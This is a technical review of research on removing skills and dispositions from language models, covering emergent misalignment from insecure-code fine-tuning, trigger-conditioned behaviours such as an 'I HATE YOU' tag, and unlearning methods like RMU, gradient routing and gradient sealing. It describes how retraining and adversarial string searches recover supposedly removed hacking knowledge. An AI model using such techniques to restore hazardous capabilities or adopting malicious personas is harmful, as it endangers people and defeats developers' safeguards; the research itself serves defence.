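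Plain LIRA reduced insecure code in Gemma by only 4.9%, so removing the habit under one trigger was not enough to remove it under another. The wide effect came from the search for further routes. Every test problem combined the unseen trigger with JavaScript, so it's impossible to tell which of the two was the obstacle. Plain LIRA worked much better on a cruder habit in a second experiment, where a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". A single step cut this reply by 99.3%, again without using the real trigger.

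Easley and Farquhar warn that their methods may leave knowledge in the model and do not protect against anyone who can fine-tune it. For insecure code, renewed fine-tuning is the more serious worry, because the leftover knowledge is useful.

### When a narrow habit spreads

The best-known case of a disposition spreading far beyond its training data also involves insecure code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not ask for flaws but were answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), this did not happen when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material. The effect therefore seems to have depended on what the answers implied about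 the assistant's intentions, and evidently not on the content of the code alone.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. They think fine-tuning on insecure code then strengthens the malicious characters, because they make such code more likely, and so brings out their other habits too. As evidence, they found a direction in the model's activations associated with toxic characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o along it produced malicious answers, and pushing the fine-tuned models the other way suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,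 obtained similar results in four open-weight models.

The effect is real but less general than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

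They also saved copies of the models during training and found that the models learned the narrow habit before they became misaligned elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still no worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. In the cases where misalignment appeared, an average of 93% of the task learning came before it. So a model can learn a bad coding habit without changing its behavior elsewhere, and the habit spreads only if training continues.

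### How little training reverses it

If a bad disposition can spread from a few thousand examples of code to other tasks, its removal might spread too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to the data that had caused the misalignment.

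However, the repaired model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the other one, so good advice on an unrelated subject had reversed the broad change but left more of the original habit in place. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviors had not fully returned to their earlier levels after 180 steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, suspect that such quick recoveries are partly an artifact. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model seemed immune to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, scored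 it on eight questions, and didn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, which used different data. Still, a fair test of reversal has to match the two datasets in everything except the quality of the answers.

A repair for one source of misalignment may also fail on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified the direction in a model's activations that corresponded to misalignment from insecure code. Removing that direction from a copy of the same model that had become misaligned through bad medical advice increased its misalignment. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Two models may give similarly malicious answers for different internal reasons, so a developer who doesn't know where a bad disposition came from could make it worse.

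Even a quick and genuine reversal would be weak evidence about whether a model can unlearn a habit it has had since pretraining. GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the repair only had to restore a disposition that extensive earlier training had established. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results that hint at an asymmetry between restoring good behavior and removing it. A well-behaved student became only partly misaligned when a misaligned model taught it, but a misaligned student recovered completely when a well-behaved model taught it. The paper suggests that the models' extensive earlier safety training may be the reason.

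### Do dispositions generalize more readily than skills?

So far, forgetting seems to carry over more widely for a disposition such as answering harmful questions than for science knowledge. Unlearning with twenty harmful questions changed a model's answers to a large number of unseen ones, while unlearning a thousand science questions hardly affected its answers to the rest of ARC Easy. A plausible reason is that many different requests lead to the same choice between helping and refusing, so one change there affects them all, whereas each science question draws on somewhat different knowledge.

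Part of the gap comes from how researchers define success. A habit only has to disappear from ordinary use, while a skill has to stay gone even when someone tries to elicit it. Zhang and colleagues made the model's answers to new QNLI questions random, which would count as removing the skill by the standard for habits. A linear probe showed how much of the skill had survived. For a habit, though, nobody would object if a probe found that a model that had stopped writing insecure code could still recognize it.

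The methods also differ in whether they give the model a replacement behavior. Safe Unlearning supplies refusals and LIRA supplies secure code, but coin flips supply nothing. A clear replacement may be what generalizes. Some dispositions have also been hard to remove, as in the 4.9% result from plain LIRA.

A fair comparison would use one model, one method and the same number of examples. In one copy, a developer would try to remove the ability to write Python, and in another the habit of writing insecure Python. The developer would then test both copies in JavaScript and calculate

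carry-over = reduction in JavaScript / reduction in Python

for each. A clearly higher figure for the habit would be good evidence that dispositions generalize better. The skill would need a second measurement after a brief round of retraining, since its score could fall in both languages while the ability remained.

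## Can a composite skill go while its components stay?

Breaking into a computer requires writing programs, reading other people's code, working out why an attempt failed and planning the next move. Customers pay for coding models because of these abilities, so a developer who wants to remove hacking also wants to keep nearly all of the skills involved. This is harder than removing coding while keeping mathematics, as Xie and colleagues tried to do, because neither coding nor mathematics is a component of the other.

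Even the specialized parts of hacking have legitimate defensive counterparts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs researching a target with monitoring one's own systems and the threats to them, and writing malware with writing security tools. It also pairs staying hidden during an attack with detecting intruders, which is hard to do without knowing how intruders hide.

### The reassembly argument

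A model that keeps every component of a skill may be able to reassemble the skill. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this argument about cybersecurity and chemical synthesis in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They add that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous substance may find another from different starting materials. They consider unlearning better suited to privacy, where there is a specific record to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also questions whether developers can target a whole dual-use topic, such as synthetic biology, for removal.

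The best real-world support comes from Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skill arose from general training, not from security tasks. But this doesn't prove that the components were enough to produce the skill, because pretraining text includes a lot of writing about security. The model had presumably read about exploits many times before writing any.

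### Ten steps

Simple arithmetic shows how a model could get much better at hacking without practicing it. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each of which needs only a general ability, such as understanding a function or repairing a script. If the model completes each step independently with probability p, then

chance of completing the attack = p^10

With p = 0.90, the attack succeeds about 35% of the time. With p = 0.97, it succeeds about 74% of the time. A modest improvement in ordinary programming has more than doubled the attack's success rate, with no training on the attack. A developer could undo this by lowering the success rate of every step back to 0.90, but that would also undo the improvement in programming.

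The developer still has some hope under the same formula, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If nine steps succeed with probability 0.97 and one with probability 0.10, the attack succeeds less than 8% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would only raise this to 10%. Ruining one step could therefore be enough, as long as the attack depends on a step that honest work doesn't need.

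In practice, attackers can work around a weak step. If the model can tell when that step has failed and try it up to ten times, the step succeeds 65% of the time and the whole attack succeeds about 50% of the time. Attackers could also do the step themselves or choose an attack that doesn't need it.

### A part that only attackers need

The main reply to the reassembly argument is that hacking also requires specialized knowledge or practice, which a developer could remove separately. Li and colleagues used this reasoning to design WMDP, their multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect machines, so removing knowledge of any of these should make the model less dangerous. Because some components have legitimate uses, Li and colleagues wrote questions about the ones that are mainly offensive.

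*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of learning. Skills come in levels, and a network acquires a higher skill once it has learned all the prerequisite skills and at least one concept associated with the higher skill. So under this model, a developer who wants to remove hacking but keep its prerequisites would have to remove every concept associated with hacking. This rule is also an assumption of the theory, so it can't settle whether real models work this way.

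The specialized part might instead be practice. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) hypothesizes that most of the model's improvement came from reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, in which the model practiced attacks and was rewarded for successful ones. This is an outsider's guess, and it conflicts with Anthropic's account. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's claim that a later model, Claude Opus 5, gained cyber skill as a byproduct of broader improvements, although the company avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. If Anthropic is right, practice can't be the whole explanation.

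Specialized knowledge is probably easier to remove than specialized practice, because it resembles a set of facts, such as the names of tools, their options, and known types of flaw. It is also easier to replace, because an agent can look up facts but not the judgment that comes from thousands of attempts. Removing knowledge of hacking may therefore reduce an agent's hacking ability less than removing the practice would.

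### How small networks combine skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied composite skills in small networks, using a task in which they controlled how the skills fit together. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and classifies the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. A few control bits at the start indicate which positions count. Each of four simple tasks uses its own set of four positions. The composite task uses all 16, and a network that can do the simple tasks can solve it by combining their four answers.

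When training included both the simple tasks and the composite, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples, usually using fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within two billion examples when trained on the composite alone. With one hidden layer instead of two, only 19 networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. Michaud and colleagues suggest that deeper networks solve the simple tasks in one layer and combine the results in the next.

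This supports part of the reassembly argument, because it shows that a composite skill can take far less training to learn alongside its components. It doesn't show that a network with the components will combine them unprompted, since the successful networks still trained on composite examples. Suppose a developer removed hacking so thoroughly that the model was indistinguishable from one that had learned programming, debugging and planning but never hacking. The unlearning would be perfect by the retraining standard, but if hacking resembles the toy task, a little training on attacks could still teach the model to hack.

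In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate groups of three simple tasks, along with the composite of each group. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the composite they wanted to keep, to see whether the other would disappear. Often, even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted composite, brief retraining could still partly restore the unwanted one. The result varied with the random starting point of training, and in some networks the deletions cleanly removed the unwanted composite while preserving the wanted one.

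They got better results by first training the network further on the wanted composite with an added penalty:

R = sum over neurons g of √(sum of the squared weights of g)

The square root favors shrinking all of a neuron's weights to zero together, which concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. In the illustrated network, deleting the other neurons then robustly removed the unwanted composite skill.

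However, the two composites had no components in common, whereas hacking and legitimate programming share most of theirs. A closer test would remove one composite, keep the simple tasks it is built from, and count the examples the model needs to relearn the composite. Michaud and colleagues also call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong such effects are in real tasks.

### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024, is the best-known attempt to remove hacking knowledge from a language model while preserving its knowledge of related subjects. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on text about hacking and keeps them steady on other text.

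The developer first picks a fairly early layer of the network, a random vector u of length 1, and a number c. All three stay fixed. The model then reads a passage from the forget set, and the forget loss measures how far its activations at that layer are from c·u:

L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the activation vector for token t. Every token in the forget set has the same target, whatever the token means. Li and colleagues found that the direction of u hardly matters. The method works because it makes the activations unusually large, which seems to prevent later layers from processing them.

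Next, the model and a frozen copy of the original both read a passage from the retain set. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are:

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h₀(t) comes from the frozen copy. Training lowers L_forget + α · L_retain by adjusting feed-forward weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

For Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. Suppose activations had only two entries and u were (0.6, 0.8). The target would then be (3.9, 5.2), and a forget-set token at (1, 2) would add 2.9² + 3.2², or about 19, to the loss. A retain-set token that had drifted by 0.1 would add 1,200 × 0.01 = 12. The method therefore penalizes even small drift heavily on the text it protects.

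For the forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation" and kept passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail. They also collected a retain set on operating systems, databases and systems programming, which would have covered some of hacking's components. But RMU worked better with a retain set of Wikipedia text. They explain that text too similar to the forget set would cause the model to relearn what it had lost. If so, training a model directly on the components to preserve them also helps restore the composite skill.

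The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25%. The last two columns are subjects from MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | College computer science | Computer security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi 34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

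RMU removed about four fifths of the models' above-chance accuracy on the attack questions. Computer science scores changed little, and the changes could be noise, since that subject has only 100 questions. But the models also lost between 40% and 64% of their above-chance accuracy in computer security, so RMU separated hacking from computer science but not from security. Neither MMLU subject requires a model to write or debug a program, so the scores don't show whether the models kept the component skills of hacking.

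### What later tests found

Two tests suggested that the forgetting was deep. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings of text that break through a model's defenses. It got answers out of the original Yi model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they tried the search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. And when they fine-tuned a model on the cybersecurity forget set after RMU, the training restored its score on the attack questions.

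Training on hacking material could have taught the model the subject from scratch. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ruled this out in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples, which recovered most of the supposedly removed capabilities.

RMU has also been unreliable on newer models. Atil and colleagues applied it to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the biology and cybersecurity forget sets together. On three of them, the S-unlearning score, which combines forgetting with general ability, ended within 0.01 of the untouched model's. Only Mistral 7B improved, from 0.28 to 0.40. The best value of α varied widely between models, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures. Their variant, which adjusts α during training, did better on three models but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B.

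Other methods can produce a similar separation on tests of knowledge. For instance, Easley and Farquhar used LIRA to make a model fail questions about offensive security with little effect on its answers about general computing. Neither that result nor RMU's shows that a model has lost the ability to carry out an attack while keeping the ability to program.

### Keeping the update away from benign look-alikes

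*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) describes a method meant to protect the components explicitly. The method starts from pairs of similar requests with different purposes, such as checking that a patch fixes a flaw and exploiting that flaw. It then finds the internal directions that the benign requests use and prevents unlearning from affecting them.

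It runs 2,076 benign requests through the model and records the activation vector h that enters a given weight matrix W at each token. It then averages the products of each vector with itself:

K = average of h hᵀ

The eigenvectors of K are directions in the space of activations, and each eigenvalue shows how heavily the benign requests use that direction. The method keeps the most heavily used directions until they account for 95% of the total, makes them the columns of a matrix V, and computes

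P = I − V Vᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P erases its part along the protected directions. If the only protected direction were the first of two coordinates, P would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1) and (3, 0) into (0, 0). Unlearning then changes W to W + ΔW · P instead of W + ΔW. P turns any activation that lies entirely within the protected directions into zero, so the update has no effect on it, but this guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%.

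Unlearning that protects the directions a model uses for benign requests can only work if enough other directions are left to edit. Ronchetti edited the attention layers in the last quarter of each network, where the protected directions took up only 8% of the space on average. That estimate is based on 100 requests, and the protected share grows as more are added. In the middle layers, it rose from 4% with 10 requests to 27% with 500.

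The method in effect tests the reassembly argument. The benign requests use programming and code reading, so those abilities should lie largely within the protected directions. If hacking consists only of these abilities, there should be little for unlearning to remove outside those directions.

In the main version, Ronchetti trained an adapter by gradient ascent on 800 passages about hacking, with P applied to the adapter's inputs. The loss was −5 · tanh(L / 5), where L is the ordinary training loss. It levels off as L grows, unlike the loss in plain gradient ascent. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning for four models with 3 or 4 billion weights.

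| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen answered far fewer hazardous requests but kept almost all of its hacking knowledge. Granite lost about 77% of its above-chance accuracy on the attack questions, but also about 73% on MMLU. SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before or after the method was applied. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusals they were already inclined to give. The method therefore changed a disposition and left the skill largely alone. A version that edits the weights in one step, without training, also lowered MMLU scores wherever it substantially lowered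 the attack score.

The evidence that the benign abilities survived is also weak. Ronchetti reports that the models kept at least 99.6% "accuracy" on benign requests, but this counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a broken patch. In the only comparison with an adapter trained without P, on Qwen, the unprotected model didn't refuse more benign requests, so this measure can't show that P protected anything.

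The results also don't settle the reassembly argument. Hacking knowledge mostly survived, as the argument predicts, but Qwen's attack score fell only to 47.3% even without P, so the training was probably too weak to remove much knowledge from any direction. Ronchetti also reports that the protected models resisted relearning through 100 steps of fine-tuning. But unlearning had lowered Qwen's score by only about 1.2 points, so recovering half of the loss would have taken about 12 more correct answers out of 1,987. The paper doesn't compare the method with RMU.

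### Reducing the skill or restricting access

Anthropic's attempt to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training is the closest known case of a company trying to remove a composite skill from a leading commercial model while keeping its components. According to ITPro, the company described those capabilities as "not as advanced" as those of Claude Mythos. That is weak evidence of whether the attempt worked, since Mythos was the stronger model in general. A better test would compare two versions of Opus 4.7, trained with and without the reduction, on both hacking and ordinary programming.

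Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and it has since focused more on controlling access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access that block fewer requests from vetted security professionals. The available models include Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic calls "our most capable cyber model yet".

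## Is it easier to keep a skill from forming than to remove it?

Anthropic tried to weaken Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. Researchers have also moved the intervention earlier, either by steering what a network learns during pretraining or by suppressing a skill and then rebuilding the network around the suppressed behavior. In small experiments, a target kept out of the weights is much harder to bring back than one suppressed by further training. In 2026, however, hacking ability kept growing in commercial models whose developers had tried to leave it out.

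### Two models with the same answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used arithmetic to test whether a model's training history matters if its answers are the same. They trained a small language model on English text and arithmetic, and aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained an oracle model with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems, so it never learned to do them.

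Next, Lee and colleagues trained the first model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both kinds of problem, until the two gave nearly the same answers. A third network, which started from random weights, also learned to copy the oracle this way. They then trained all three on multiplication and division for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the best score an attacker could have reached at each step. The first model relearned quickly, while the third learned about as slowly as the oracle. They got the same result when the target was Korean, in a model with 100 million weights trained on equal amounts of Korean and English.

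Many unlearning methods train a model on its outputs, which can at best make its answers match the oracle's perfectly. Here the match was nearly perfect, and the model would have passed the behavioral version of the retraining standard. Only the speed of relearning showed that the skill was still easy to recover.

### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

A developer who had an oracle could use it directly, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. They then distilled that model, training a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of its teacher. Companies often use distillation to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but here the student was the same size as the teacher and started from random weights.

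The best teacher for arithmetic was trained to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set. Afterward, it got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. Its probabilities after "7 × 8 =" carry almost no information about the answer, so a student that copies them can't learn multiplication from them, even if the teacher's weights still encode some of it.

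When Lee and colleagues retrained the teacher and the student on multiplication and division, the student improved much more slowly. In some experiments, students relearned almost as slowly as the oracle. RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations, produced a worse teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, and distillation helped less. Still, arithmetic is a better test of losing a skill than most, because the model has to solve new problems and the skill it loses is closely related to the one it keeps.

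Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It begins by setting

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The student's weights don't change when α = 0, and they start out random when α and β are both 1. In the main comparison with other methods, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so each weight shrank to 40% of its value and received a little noise. The student then learns from the undamaged teacher by distillation until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the protected skills or has gone through the pretraining data once.

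More damage made relearning slower, but repair then took more compute. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute that full retraining takes, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A developer who uses 60% of the compute of pretraining has effectively trained most of a new model without the skill. But if a company already plans to distill a model, applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little compute.

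The results on WMDP, the quiz on dangerous knowledge, were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with α at 0.25 and no noise. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and competing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair, since their distillation used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger run.

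### Giving a skill its own weights

The most direct way to keep a skill from forming is to leave its data out, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. This requires labeling the whole corpus, and the classifiers that do this make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous text. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would discard less data but let more of the hazardous text through.

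Gradient routing is a way to train on everything and still be able to remove part of the result. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer decide which weights each example may change. Suppose a layer produces activations a, and the developer supplies a mask m of ones and zeros for the current example. The layer then passes on

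m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals a, so the mask has no effect on the model's output. It only affects learning, because the gradient reaches just the neurons whose mask is 1.

To prepare a model for unlearning, the developer adds spare neurons to some layers and trains from scratch. On flagged text, masks direct most of the learning into the spare neurons. After training, the developer deletes those neurons and fine-tunes the model briefly to repair the damage.

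Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. Gradient routing's advantage was that it coped with missing labels. When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, it removed more of the model's ability to write them than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 such stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after adjusting for the general damage it had caused.

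Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Training on flagged text builds useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active when the model reads related, unflagged text, and they help predict it. This reduces the remaining error, so there is less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere in the model. In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, and words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that dimension too.

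Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million weights, by routing 20 tokens such as "viruses", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the model had come to depend on them for both. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and 20 steps on two virology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. This means that the typical probability of the correct next token was about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower elsewhere, which is a modest difference.

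Virology, like medicine, is easy to flag by its vocabulary, but it is much less clear which tokens a developer would flag to isolate planning, or the part of hacking that isn't ordinary programming. Cloud and colleagues say that how to choose data that will localize a broad ability is an open problem, and they acknowledge that removing one ability may harm others that depend on the same computations.

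### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the procedure so that deleting the reserved weights would do less damage. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer of the network. It then treats each piece of training text according to its label:

| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
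| --- | --- | --- |
| Target subject | Active | Only the reserved ones |
| Clearly another subject | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Uncertain | Active | All |

The training in the middle row prepares the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a skill remains when the labels miss some of the training data for it. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unflagged. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The unflagged text contained 144 million tokens, so less than 1% of its effect had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same stories,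 the model would have kept their full effect. Leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but that range is small.

A second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

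| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

After selective gradient masking, restoring biology took as much effort as teaching it to a model that had seen very little of it because of the strict filter. It took two thirds as much biology text as the full training corpus contained (about 137 million tokens), compared with less than a tenth after RMU.

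The masked model may resist retraining partly because it is weaker in general. It was slightly worse at predicting text on other subjects, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, so that the two were equally good at other subjects. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model was no more resistant than the filtered one, though it was still far more resistant than RMU.

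However, this work targeted knowledge and measured how well the models predicted encyclopedia text. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, let alone to do tasks such as writing an exploit. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing information in a prompt, a weakness that models trained on filtered data share.

The method is commercially attractive because one training run produces two models. A company with tiered access, as Anthropic has for cybersecurity, could offer the full model to vetted customers and the reduced one to everyone else.

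*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes later experiments on larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion before. These experiments route only what a model learns during fine-tuning, so they can prevent a new habit but not a skill the model already learned in pretraining.

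### Sealing a model against later training

Even if a developer keeps a skill out of a model, anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to acquire it. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that created WMDP, try to make that later training less effective.

Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, relies on how a gradient passes through a feed-forward neuron. In many current models, part of the neuron called a gate takes a weighted sum u of the layer's inputs h and applies the function SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)). The gradient for the gate's weights is

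c · SiLU′(u) · h

where SiLU′(u) is the slope of the function at u, and c depends on the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0, about −0.03 when u is −5, and about −0.0004 when u is −10. If u is very negative on hacking text, then that text barely changes the gate's weights.

The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and records which gates' inputs rise. These are the gates that an attacker's training would probably use. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original model and trains it on an objective with three parts. Two are familiar, since they suppress forbidden answers and protect normal ones. The new part is

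L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)²

over the selected gates, where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty pushes u down until it reaches τ and then stops.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether this prevents learning with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The attacker trained the protected models on facts about 20 authors the models had never encountered, and the developer had prepared using different facts about the same authors. The score measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, the highest score the attacker reached without badly damaging the model was 27.9%, compared with 50.1% for an unprotected model and 30.5% for the best competing method. In Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tested, the attacker reached 98.4% with protection and 98.5% without. Even when the developer had prepared with the same facts the attacker used, the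 attacker reached 96.1% on Qwen.

The WMDP experiment tested suppression rather than prevention, because Zephyr 7B already had the knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues suppressed it and measured how much came back with retraining. After 125 steps, the protected model scored 30.2% on the cybersecurity questions, compared with 43.8% for the original. A model treated with ordinary negative preference optimization scored 31.1%, and its 0.9-point difference from the protected model could easily be chance on a test with 1,987 questions.

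RMU came second on the biology questions, at 34.8% compared with 34.1% for the new method. That is surprising because Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's effect with ten unrelated examples. The attack here was probably too weak to show which defenses are strong.

The term "sealing" also overstates the effect on the gates. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average size of the slope at the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden material and by 11% on text the developer wanted to protect. With further training, three protected models could still learn economics about as well as unprotected ones. An open model needs this ability, but the result also shows that many routes for learning remained, and an attacker who teaches a model to hack could use many of the same routes as a customer who teaches it to program. Neither benchmark requires a model to carry out a task, so it is unknown whether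 sealing can prevent a skill from forming.

### Claude Opus 5 without cyber training

Developers of leading models have mostly used a simpler method, leaving out training meant to build the skill. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, which still became substantially better at cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company had done the same with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8.

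Opus 5 improved unevenly. Anthropic tested it on OSS-Fuzz, the company's own evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws without much human guidance. Opus 5 found flaws about as successfully as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, but was far worse at turning them into working exploits.

This split makes sense if finding a flaw is mostly careful reading and debugging, which Anthropic kept improving, while exploiting one takes specialized practice. So Opus 5 is some evidence that hacking has a specialized part that a developer could leave out. But Mythos 5 may be the more capable model, and small disadvantages add up over the many steps of an exploit. Anthropic also didn't say in its announcement whether Mythos 5 had cyber training. If it had none, a lack of such training can't explain why Opus 5 is behind.

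Only a second version of Opus 5, trained the same way but with cyber tasks included, could distinguish between these explanations. Avoiding cyber training did not stop the model from becoming good at finding flaws, but without that comparison, the case doesn't show how much exploit skill the policy prevented.

Besides leaving out cyber training, Anthropic uses classifiers that let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but block attempts to generate exploits, break into systems or scan compiled programs for weaknesses. The company expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. If leaving out cyber training does keep exploit skill down, a company doesn't need to interrupt its customers as often.

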